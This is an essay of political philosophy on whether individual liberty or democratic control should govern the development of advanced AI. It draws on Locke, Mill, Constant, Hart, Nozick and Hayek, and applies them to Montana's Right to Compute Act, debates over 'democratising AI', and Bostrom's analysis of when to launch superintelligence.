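# Who Should Decide About AI: Individual Liberty and Democratic Control of Transformative Technology

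## Two liberal ideas about who decides

Liberalism, the political tradition that starts from the freedom and equality of persons, holds both that adults may run their own lives and that people should share in the decisions that bind them all. These two ideas are compatible in most of daily life, but they conflict over advanced artificial intelligence. A few private companies are using their own money and staff to build what may prove to be a transformative technology, one that would change the conditions of life for nearly everyone, including those who never use it. Liberals therefore disagree about who may decide whether anyone builds such AI, how fast, and under what safeguards.

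The disagreement came up on American television on 16 November 2025, when CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, said that nobody had voted for so large a change in society. Amodei agreed, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and gave this as a reason for favouring regulation. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, *Fortune*, 2026).

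*Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, responded within days that the regulation Amodei wants is conveniently the kind Anthropic can afford. The clip circulated again a year later, and *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a conservative column in Townhall that wrongly dates the interview to November 2026, took up Cooper's question directly. It argues that no one elected Amodei or Altman and no one should have, because they answer to a market that rewards useful products and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. On this view, democracy is for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. But if advanced AI would give its makers power over other people, the column's own test makes AI a proper subject for a vote.

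### Authority over one's own life

The first liberal idea, self-determination, is that each adult has authority over their own life, body, property and agreements. John Locke gave an early and lasting account of it in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people are by nature free and equal, and that each person owns themselves, their labour and, within limits, the things they improve by it. He also held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it.

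Immanuel Kant started instead from autonomy, which he described in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as the capacity of a rational will to give itself the law it follows. A being with that capacity has a dignity, so others must not treat it merely as a means. This theory of moral agency does not license people to do as they like. Its political counterpart is a right to be independent of other people's choices, so far as everyone else can have the same independence. Kant applied this idea to government in a 1793 essay, arguing that rulers who treat their subjects as children, unable to tell what is good for them, practise the worst despotism imaginable.

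Most later disputes concern a rule from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), now called the harm principle. Under this rule, society may restrain a person against their will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is not a sufficient reason, so others may reason with them, plead with them or warn them, but not force them. Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Unlike Locke, he did not appeal to natural right. He thought each person has the most at stake in their own life and knows the most about it, so outsiders who overrule them will usually interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He applied the principle only to adults in societies he judged capable of improvement through discussion. He accepted despotism in other societies, a position few liberals would now defend.

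The principle needs a line between conduct that concerns only oneself and conduct that concerns others, and Mill expected critics to deny that such a line exists. He granted that a man who drinks himself into ruin also harms his family and neighbours. He answered that society may intervene when conduct breaches a particular duty or hurts particular people. Society should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but it may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, or a spendthrift for failing to pay his creditors. *On Liberty* takes a case out of the province of liberty wherever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to one person or to the public. Mill thought society should tolerate merely contingent injury, which breaches no duty and hurts no identifiable person, for the sake of freedom.

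Mill also left within the sphere of liberty whatever affects other people "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". When conduct does harm others, society has what Mill called jurisdiction over it, but must still ask whether interfering would do more good than holding back. The person might act better if left alone, or control might bring evils worse than the harm. So a reader can fully accept the harm principle, agree that AI development endangers bystanders, and still oppose regulating it. Townhall's claim that competition punishes bad risks works best as an argument about whether interference is wise, since it doesn't affect society's jurisdiction.

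### A share in common decisions

Locke's premise also leads to the second liberal idea. If only consent can bring free people under a law, then those who live under the law must have agreed to it in some way. Locke's solution was that individuals consent, openly or tacitly, to form one political body, and in doing so bind themselves to what its majority decides. He wrote that a government may not tax a man without his own consent, but he defined that consent as the majority's, given either directly or through its representatives. Someone who voted against the tax may therefore question in what sense they consented to it.

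Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to close that gap in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wanted a form of association in which each person would unite with all the others yet obey only themselves and stay as free as before. This required the whole body of citizens to make the laws for the common good, which Rousseau called following the general will. He argued that citizens who obey such a law obey a rule of their own, and that those who lost the vote had misjudged the general will. Mill found this sort of language misleading. He wrote that so-called self-government is "not the government of each by himself, but of each by all the rest". In practice, the will of the people is the will of the most numerous or most active part of them, and that part may want to oppress the others.

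The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant had already argued in an 1819 lecture, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, that the two kinds of freedom belong to different societies. Citizens of the ancient republics debated war and peace in the public square, voted on laws and judged their magistrates. They had almost no independence in private; in Sparta a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the officials. Modern people want to speak, choose a profession, worship, travel and dispose of their property without asking permission, and to have some influence on government. Constant traced the change to the size of modern states, the end of slavery in Europe and the growth of commerce. A Spartan could feel the effect of his vote, whereas a voter in a large country can hardly detect it. Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*,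 notes that the ancient conception had animated Rousseau and much of the ideology of the French Revolution. Constant blamed many of the Revolution's evils on the confusion of the two conceptions.

But Constant also warned that modern people, busy with their own affairs, may give up their share of political power too easily, to rulers who are glad to take it. He argued that political liberty guarantees private liberty, and that someone who neglects it is like a tenant who ignores the sand under the house because he lives on the first floor. His remedy was representation, which he compared to a rich man employing stewards: the owner delegates the work, watches closely and dismisses anyone who betrays his trust. Cooper's question is strongest in these terms. Amodei and Altman make decisions with public consequences, but the public did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them. Their customers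 can leave, but people who were never customers do not have that option.

Isaiah Berlin recast the contrast as two questions in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. Negative liberty concerns how far a person can act without interference from others, and positive liberty concerns who or what determines what that person does. Berlin argued that the answers can vary independently, since an easy-going despot might leave his subjects more private freedom than a democracy leaves its citizens. He worried more about positive liberty because rulers had so often claimed to speak for people's true or higher selves while coercing them. In the case of AI, a argument for leaving laboratories alone does not show that their executives should govern the results, nor does an argument for public control show how much research the public should restrict.

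### Moral argument and the power of the majority

Giving everyone a say in common decisions raises the question of whether a majority may enforce whatever moral view it holds. British lawyers argued about this after 1957, when the government-appointed Wolfenden Committee recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. Patrick Devlin, a judge, objected in a 1959 lecture. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may use the law to protect that morality as it uses the law against treason. As a test, he proposed that the law might suppress a practice if ordinary reasonable people felt real disgust and indignation at it.

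H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied most fully to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Hart said Devlin had moved, without offering evidence, from the plausible claim that every society needs some shared morality to the claim that any change in a society's present morality amounts to its destruction. Hart also distinguished democracy from what he called moral populism, the belief that the majority, because it should hold political power, has a moral right to dictate how everyone lives. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967.

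Under Hart's position, people may still voice their moral opinions. Mill had wanted more of this, with citizens using persuasion to urge one another towards better aims. On the liberal view, everyone may join the argument, but winning it does not entitle anyone to police private conduct. Someone who finds it degrading to confide in a chatbot may say so, but Hart's reasoning protects people who continue to do it.

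It gives much less protection to the company that trains the model. Hart asked Devlin for evidence that sex between men in private would damage society, whereas AI executives have themselves predicted social upheaval from their work. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei says AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A forecast is weaker than evidence, and critics accuse him of exaggerating to help his business, but his forecast does make AI development a question of effects on others. Mill thought majorities were more reliable on such questions than on private conduct, since they need only judge how a practice would affect their own interests. His reasoning applies less well to a technology whose main effects nobody has yet experienced, and Townhall relies on this weakness when it says that voters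 cannot see the future.

### Three decisions under one name

Cooper and Amodei were discussing slightly different questions. Cooper said that nobody had voted for this change, which is about whether to build the technology at all. Amodei answered with regulation, which concerns how fast to build it and with what safeguards. Companies have most often consulted the public on a third question, which is what values an AI system should follow and what people should use it for.

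This is the journalist Garrison Lovely's central complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles for Claude's behaviour, but Anthropic alone decided whether and how to use their input. Lovely considers this little more than market research, in which people may adjust the AI but not ask whether it should exist. Amodei has since gone further in public statements, telling CBS in September 2026 that some joint governance by democratically elected governments might be the right direction, and that it would take years. Lovely contrasts this with Amodei's own estimate that very powerful AI could arrive within about a year, which would mean public control came after the main decision. Lovely adds that no public would choose to build such systems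 if asked, though this part of his essay cites no polling to support the claim.

The three decisions differ in how far individuals can make them separately. People can largely choose values and uses for themselves, since one person can use a cautious model, another a blunt one, and a third none at all. They cannot decide separately whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work, because one person's refusal does not change everyone else's exposure. Speed and safeguards fall somewhere in between, because a company can test its own models more carefully than the law requires but cannot slow its competitors.

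An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A country might approve of building advanced AI and still think the present pace reckless. The questions do overlap, though. A safeguard that no developer could meet is effectively a ban, and anyone who consults the public about how Claude should behave has assumed that Claude will go on existing. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Many American states had begun to legislate by the following February; Rogelberg counts 38 with some measure on transparency or safety.

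### What "democratising AI" means

Companies often say that they are democratising AI, which sounds like an answer to Cooper. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims that the phrase can describe. Democratising *use* means making AI tools available to more people, as Microsoft promised when it spoke of taking AI out of the ivory tower. Democratising *development* means letting more people help to design and build the systems, for instance by publishing a model so that others can modify it. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on BLOOM, a language model that functions in 46 languages, with this aim. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money, through taxes or through the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a firm would bind itself to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, such as one per cent of the world's economic output. Democratising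 *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about "if, how, and by whom" AI should be used, developed and shared.

Only the last of these is about collective self-government. The others spread access or income, and they can conflict with it. If citizens decided that some models were too dangerous to publish, democratic governance would restrict democratic development. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software, which only a small group of researchers needs and which others could easily use to design toxins. They conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is worth having only where the people it affects would want it. They also suggest that people who mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

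A believer in self-determination can object to that ranking because it makes a person's access to a tool depend on what their neighbours would choose. Under the harm principle, the neighbours have no right to refuse someone an ordinary writing assistant. The ranking is more persuasive for tools that are more dangerous to third parties, which is why the drug-discovery case is persuasive.

Researchers use the word as loosely as companies do. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that invoke democratisation. It found that 59 per cent did not state how democratisation would happen and 75 per cent did not state what it was for. Where papers did name a goal, it was mainly wider access and use. A single annotator coded the papers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya,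 Redman and colleagues (2024) favour democratic governance and set out levels by which an organisation could measure its progress towards it. They see a promising first step in the exercise that Lovely dismisses. The two verdicts can be compatible, since a panel may improve a model's principles without having any power over the decision to train it.

People can even use the word to support opposite remedies. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", which is close to Cooper's worry. As Seger and colleagues point out, he was defending his company's choice to publish its image model for anyone to download. He wanted to disperse control among individuals. Collective control would have required a collective decision about whether to publish the model, but Stability AI made that decision itself.

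### Why both ideas claim AI development

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, seems at first to be a clear case for self-determination. The people who sell or rent it computers, work for it as engineers or buy access to its models have all agreed to do so. Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees and about 300,000 business customers when CBS News visited. Mill counted the freedom to combine with others, for any purpose that does not harm outsiders, among the basic liberties.

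The effects of AI also reach people who did not agree to its use. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the choice that produced it. Factory smoke is the usual example, but externalities can also be good. If AI helps to cure most cancers, as Amodei hopes, patients who never dealt with Anthropic will benefit. Lost jobs are harder to classify. Mill held, later in *On Liberty*, that people who lose out in fair competition have no right to protection from that loss. A liberal who follows him will not treat unemployment by itself as a wrong, even if the unemployed deserve help. Espionage is a clearer case because its victims did not agree to it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on companies and foreign governments.

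Risk imposition is an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who speeds through a village imposes a risk on the people there even if everyone gets home safely. Amodei told CBS that his company thinks about misuse and about losing control of the model, and either could injure people who have never used it. Mill's phrase about a definite risk of damage seems to cover such cases, but the question of how definite a risk must be before others may forbid it troubled even Robert Nozick, the leading libertarian philosopher of the last century.

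The bystander can therefore appeal to both liberal ideas. They can object, as an individual with authority over their own body, that someone else has put it at risk without permission. They can also claim a vote as a citizen, on the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The developer can appeal to the first idea too, since a rule against training a model restrains people working with their own property and willing partners.

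## The case for freedom to build

Opponents of collective control over AI make four arguments, often without distinguishing them. They appeal to the rights of builders, the ignorance of regulators, the choices of customers, and the danger that majorities pose to minorities. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

### Tools, code and the burden of proof

Libertarians hold that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, which others and the state may not override without consent. People may think, write, experiment on their own premises and buy machines with their own money. AI research combines these activities, and libertarians see no reason why the combination should require a permit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a state's only legitimate powers are those that its members had as individuals and passed on to it.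 It follows that a majority may not vote to forbid a programmer to run a program if no individual had the right to forbid it.

American campaigners call the resulting claim a right to compute. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, argue that lawful computing should be presumed free unless the government gives a narrow and compelling reason to restrict it. They imagine a family that needs official approval because its home server is too powerful, and object that the state would be regulating access to computing power when nobody had done anything harmful. They make the same objection to SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024 that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. They grant that the bill was aimed only at those developers, but think it would have made lower thresholds easier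 to impose later.

American courts have partly accepted this argument. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court agreed that source code is protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. Both points would apply to a published AI model, since researchers learn from it and anyone can use it.

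By "lawful", Barkley and Chinault evidently mean that computing is allowed unless someone uses it for something already illegal, such as theft or fraud. If the word covered only what the legislature has not yet forbidden, the right would offer no protection against a ban on training large models.

The main objection to the rights argument starts from Nozick's own premise. One neighbour may stop a programmer from seriously endangering her, so a million neighbours may stop him too. The presumption then protects the home server but not a system that could injure people who never agreed to it. Barkley and Chinault answer that governments should regulate harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone, since existing law deals with most of what worries people. This works for fraud, where there is an offender to punish, but less well for a loss of control over a powerful system, because the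 harm would come from what the system can do and punishment would come too late. Barkley and Chinault also accept some precautions where AI runs critical infrastructure, including risk-management policies and sometimes a human override. They therefore disagree with the supporters of SB 1047 mostly about which systems are dangerous enough to need precautions.

### What regulators cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a case for economic freedom that does not depend on anybody's rights. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the information an economy needs never exists in one place. It is spread among millions of people who know their particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, which worker has an unusual skill, or which customer would accept a substitute. A planning office cannot collect this information, because it changes daily and the people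 who have it often could not write it down. Prices let people adjust to changes they know nothing about. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek extended the point to discovery in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Nobody can tell in advance which person's use of freedom will produce something valuable, so a society that wants discoveries has to leave people free to try many experiments that will fail. If officials permitted only experiments whose benefits they could already foresee, they would rule out the ones they could learn the most from. Barkley and Chinault offer a small example from Japan, where a bakery's checkout used software that recognised pastries by their shape. Medical researchers later adapted the software to look for cancer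 cells.

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, built a policy on this reasoning in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Permissionless innovation means that governments allow new technology by default and restrain it only after someone has shown harm. Under the opposing precautionary approach, the innovator must first show that the technology is safe. Thierer argues that mistakes are easier to correct under the permissionless policy, because once a bad product is on the market, people can see its faults, and customers, competitors, courts and legislators can respond. When regulators keep a good product off the market, nobody can see what people lost, so nobody corrects the error. His favourite example is the commercial internet, which American governments of the 1990s largely allowed to grow without licensing it.

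People can learn from mistakes only if they survive them and can undo them. They can recover from a faulty shopping site, but might not from a system that escaped its makers' control. Thierer makes an exception for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The exception is narrower than it looks, because the AI disaster that worries people most would be irreversible but not immediate. There might be no clear sign of it until it was too late to respond, and a rule that allowed intervention only after such a sign would then fail to prevent the kind of harm it was meant to cover.

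Hayek's premise also fits some questions about AI better than others. Knowledge of how AI might help a farmer or a translator is widely scattered, and a government that tried to choose the best uses would do it badly. But knowledge of what an unreleased model can do is held mostly by the company that trained it. A duty to publish test results would spread that knowledge without central planning. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the price system does not account for the smoke and noise of factories, and that the community must find another way to deal with them. His argument still counts against badly designed safeguards. A legislator who sets a threshold of computing power is guessing which systems will be dangerous, and engineers may soon achieve the same abilities with less computing power.

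### Buying as a kind of vote

Dmitri Bolt's Townhall column goes further and argues that the public already directs AI democratically through what it buys, even though people's purchases often contradict what they tell pollsters. He calls the free market "a different form of democracy", in which customers show people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos whether their ideas are any good. Bolt thinks a real vote would do worse, because fear outweighs other feelings and a society that voted on each advance would probably stop advancing. He argues that voting can provide legitimacy, since it lets people consent to power and remove it, but that an economy needs competence.

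Bolt could have made the comparison with voting stronger. A voter chooses between two or three bundles of policies every few years, whereas a customer judges one product at a time and can change their mind the same day. Ten per cent of customers can also be enough to keep a company in business, while a minority of that size usually gets nothing from an election.

But someone who pays for a chatbot can consent only to its effects on themselves, and cannot accept on a neighbour's behalf the risk that the next model helps a stranger make a weapon. Influence in a market also depends on money, so a large firm that wants cheaper labour has more say than the people whose jobs it would replace.

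The purchases and the polls may also be consistent with each other. Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, an essay largely friendly to AI users, reports that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. For most uses, more people say AI helps than say it hurts, yet Americans also think it is more likely to make society worse. A commuter can drive to work every day and still wish the city had fewer cars, because leaving one car at home would barely change the traffic. In the same way, a person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and does not stop anyone from training a stronger one. A subscription therefore shows that the tool is worth its price to the subscriber, but it is poor evidence that they want the technology to go further.

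Libertarians reply that most of the externalities people complain of are either speculative or ordinary competition. Economists have long distinguished harm that works through prices, such as losing customers to a cheaper rival, from harm such as poisoned water. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot suffers the first kind, and Mill too held that people have no right to be protected from it. Masley makes a related point about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. As far as he can tell, they trouble their neighbours no more than other industries do, and most of the stories about dry taps and evacuated towns prove unfounded when checked. He suspects that people who dislike AI users are drawn to externalities because they can then present their dislike as self-defence. He offers this as his own impression and gives no measurements.

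The reply answers many complaints, but it applies only to most externalities, and the bystander needs just one that is large enough to have a case. Calling a danger speculative isn't a reason to dismiss it either, since every risk is speculative until the harm occurs. The dispute is therefore still about how definite a risk must be before others may forbid it.

### The town and the mosque

Masley's main argument concerns minorities. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims ask to buy land for a mosque. Most of their neighbours believe it would teach a false religion that sends people to hell, so the Muslims will probably lose. Letting a town control how people use its land would then allow the majority to impose its faith, even though the rule sounds fair.

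Masley uses the case to separate two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how others govern them, while preventing any group from forcing its idea of the good life on the rest. Homogenising democracy assumes that good people already agree on the right values, and treats politics as the work of finding those values and applying them to everyone. He sees this second idea in the claim by opponents of data centres that nobody is asking for AI. Many millions of people are, and saying otherwise excludes them from the public. He thinks a product should obviously be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest are indifferent.

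Masley applies the same reasoning to the values built into AI models. A chatbot that followed the median American would express uncertainty about evolution and, going by one poll he cites, would rate Jefferson Davis, president of the slaveholding Confederacy, more favorably than current models do. People who want models to be more democratic would often dislike the result. He would prefer different communities to have their own powerful models, with none presented as speaking for everybody.

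Montana came close to a real vote of this kind in 2026. Kassi Solberg, who lives near the site of a proposed data-centre campus of roughly 5,000 acres, started an initiative in Yellowstone County so that "voters — not bureaucrats" would decide. *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew) reports that any company building or expanding a data centre would have needed the approval of two-thirds of registered voters. Not voting would have had the same effect as voting no, so if turnout fell below two-thirds, even a unanimous vote could not have approved a project. County lawyers doubted that the proposal was constitutional, because the state's supreme court had recently struck down a similar initiative on wind farms. The attempt failed before the autumn elections, as did one in Butte-Silver Bow. Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers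 in Montana* (2026) reports that another is under way in Yellowstone County for the spring.

The mosque is a persuasive example partly because it threatens no one. Its opponents object to what people would believe and say inside it. Masley's argument succeeds against similar objections to AI, such as those of people who call all machine writing worthless and want to stop others from reading it. But a 5,000-acre industrial site affects its neighbours in ways that a place of worship does not, and a system that could disable a power grid affects them more. Masley recognises this. He compares dangerous AI to a neighbour's nuclear weapon, and he accepts that citizens may demand interventions he would not normally consider against existential risk, new weapons or an extreme concentration of power. His argument therefore makes a much stronger case for the freedom to use a chatbot than for a company's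 freedom to train a superintelligence.

Real democracies also protect mosques while still regulating construction. In the United States, a law passed by Congress in 2000 requires local authorities to show a compelling reason, and to use the least restrictive means, when their planning rules substantially burden religious worship. A mosque must still meet the fire code. Supporters of a right to compute want nearly the same test for restrictions on computers. This raises the question of whether owning a data centre deserves the protection that Americans give to worship.

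### Reasons to hurry

A sick person may have a further reason to want AI built quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive today, setting aside future generations. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

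His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. Expected remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

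(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years to life, and then the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so the acceptable risk falls to one in three.

A more realistic version of the choice lets people delay the launch. Further safety work lowers the risk, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longer if people care less about distant years, or if they would refuse an even bet between doubling their remaining life and dying now, as most would. Bostrom also expects safety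 research to go fastest once the finished system is available to study. In his models, it is therefore often best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use.

When people should want transformative AI launched depends partly on how long they can wait. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that five years of research would cut the risk to 10 per cent. A seriously ill woman who can expect to live two more years has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of surviving the delay. Launching now gives her an 80 per cent chance of a long life, and waiting gives her about 7 per cent. A healthy young man will almost certainly survive the five years, so waiting raises his chances from 80 per cent to about 90. It is reasonable for her to want the launch now and for him to want it later. Bostrom concludes that the old, the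 sick and the poor should, other things equal, want an earlier date than the comfortable and secure, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

Actual people do not always fit this pattern. Olle Häggström is 58 and worries about whether AI will let him reach 65, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people hold different beliefs about the danger and many care about their grandchildren. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that people also want the world not to end, a preference that is left out when only their own remaining years are counted.

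The comparison with surgery fails because not everyone at risk has consented. A heart patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks their own life, and Mill would have let them. An early launch of superintelligence would also risk the young man's life. Bostrom's method doesn't resolve this, because he mostly works out what would be best for the world's population as a whole, and a libertarian cannot accept endangering one person without consent for the sake of another's expected gain. The argument does show that people would die because of delay and that they have a claim to be heard. It gives the sick a strong case for access to experimental medicine, where the risk can be limited to those who accept it.

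Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply particular policy recommendations, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit a later one, push work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the paper leaves out important factors.

### The right to compute becomes law

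The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April, made Montana the first American state to put the rights argument into a statute. The Act grounds the right to compute in the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. Any government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. The rule binds counties and towns as well as the state.

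MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The government carries the burden of proof. It must name an interest of the highest order in protecting the public, show that the restriction is needed to serve it, and show that nothing less restrictive would do. The Act gives four examples of such an interest:

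- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk-management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances, such as excessive noise, from data-centre buildings

The list is open-ended, so a court could accept preventing a catastrophe as a fifth item. The word "demonstrably" would make this difficult, because a state that wanted to make developers test a model before training a larger one would have to prove the rule was needed when the harm had never happened. Montana has in effect written permissionless innovation into its standard of evidence, and the main exception protecting bystanders is for nuisance.

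Before the Act passed, legislators also weakened its one safety duty. The original bill required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final text requires only a reasonable risk-management policy, which the operator may write after the system is running. Some supporters still describe the stronger version. For example, the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says the Montana law includes a shutdown mechanism, but the final text does not contain one.

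Thierer hoped other states would copy Montana "to counter the fear-based narratives", according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has published a model bill nearly identical to Montana's, the *Right to Compute Act*. Critics mentioned in the Gizmodo article expect such laws to help mainly large corporations by keeping local governments away from their projects.

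Few states have followed so far. Ohio's bill has gone furthest among those still pending. A House committee approved an amended text on 10 June 2026, but Ohio House's *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House as of August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would cover developing AI as well as owning and using it. It would restrain state agencies and local governments but exempt the legislature, which could still pass a strict AI law without meeting the test. New Hampshire's bill, which added privacy to the grounds for the right, did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it went to interim study, and the state's House had earlier killed a constitutional amendment on the same subject. A South Carolina bill went to committee in early 2026, and one in Idaho failed in committee. Arizona enacted a narrower law in 2025 that stops local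 governments from restricting an individual's computing at home.

Most state legislation has gone the other way. States had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws in the year to 1 July, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

Montana's Act is now being tested in court. In October 2026 the city of Missoula widened its definition of a data centre and tightened the rules on where one may go. CubCloud AI, a local firm with 18 employees and a data centre of 850 square feet, sued the city the following month with the help of two free-market groups, the Frontier Institute and the Goldwater Institute. The company says the ordinance prevents it from growing and that its new buildings would cause no noise, smells or other nuisance. The city answers that the Act does not let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please". Local officials elsewhere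 in the state have complained that the Act hampers the public's power to regulate unpopular development (Vanderby 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, accepts some limits on the right he claims. In *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (MTPR, 2026), he says that much larger data centres should face strict regulation, and that the city should treat his firm differently from them, as it would treat a local grocery differently from a Walmart. The Act he relies on does not distinguish by size.

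## Why rights against harm do not settle questions of risk

Libertarian theory clearly forbids acts that are certain to injure someone who has not consented, but it has no equally clear rule for acts that will probably injure nobody. A company that trains a powerful AI model does not intend to hurt bystanders and may never hurt any. Bystanders can object that the company exposes them to risk, but the strength of that objection depends on whether exposure alone violates a right.

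If imposing any risk of harm on people without their consent violated their rights, driving to work would violate the rights of every pedestrian on the route, since each trip carries a small chance of killing one of them. An airline could not fly over a house without the owner's permission, and a tenant would need the agreement of everyone in the building to light a gas stove. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, because people who respected such a right could do almost nothing.

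Suppose instead that only actual harm violates a right. A man loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. If the chamber is empty, as it is five times out of six, he has not violated the stranger's rights under this rule. Until he fires, a witness who wants to knock the gun away cannot tell whether she would be preventing a killing or interfering with someone who is about to violate nobody's rights.

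Counting only actual harm may not avoid paralysis. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out that many everyday acts have large consequences that nobody can foresee. A driver who stops for coffee slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, and over the years this changes who dies in which accident. If it is wrong to cause deaths, and nearly every act eventually causes some, people should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill think the best way to avoid this conclusion is to accept very demanding duties to benefit others in the long run. A libertarian is more likely to reply that the driver isn't responsible for accidents that happen only because of many other people's free choices.

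Neither extreme works, so a theory of risk has to protect both the people exposed to a risk and the people whose activities create it. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) looks for principles that respect both groups.

### Nozick on paying for harm afterwards

A research project at Stockholm University credits Nozick with being the first to discuss what risk means for moral rights, in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a territory where most people pay a private agency to protect them, while a few independents punish wrongdoers on their own judgement. An independent might be right about who robbed him, but he might also hurt an innocent client of the agency, so the agency would like to stop him first. Nozick's theory of the state therefore depended on showing that people may sometimes forbid conduct that is merely risky.

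Nozick pictured each person's rights as a border around them. Others may cross it with consent, so a surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees. He asked whether crossings without consent should be forbidden, or allowed as long as the victim is fully compensated, meaning left no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. A general rule allowing crossings with compensation would suit a technology company, which could release a product without asking anyone and settle the claims later.

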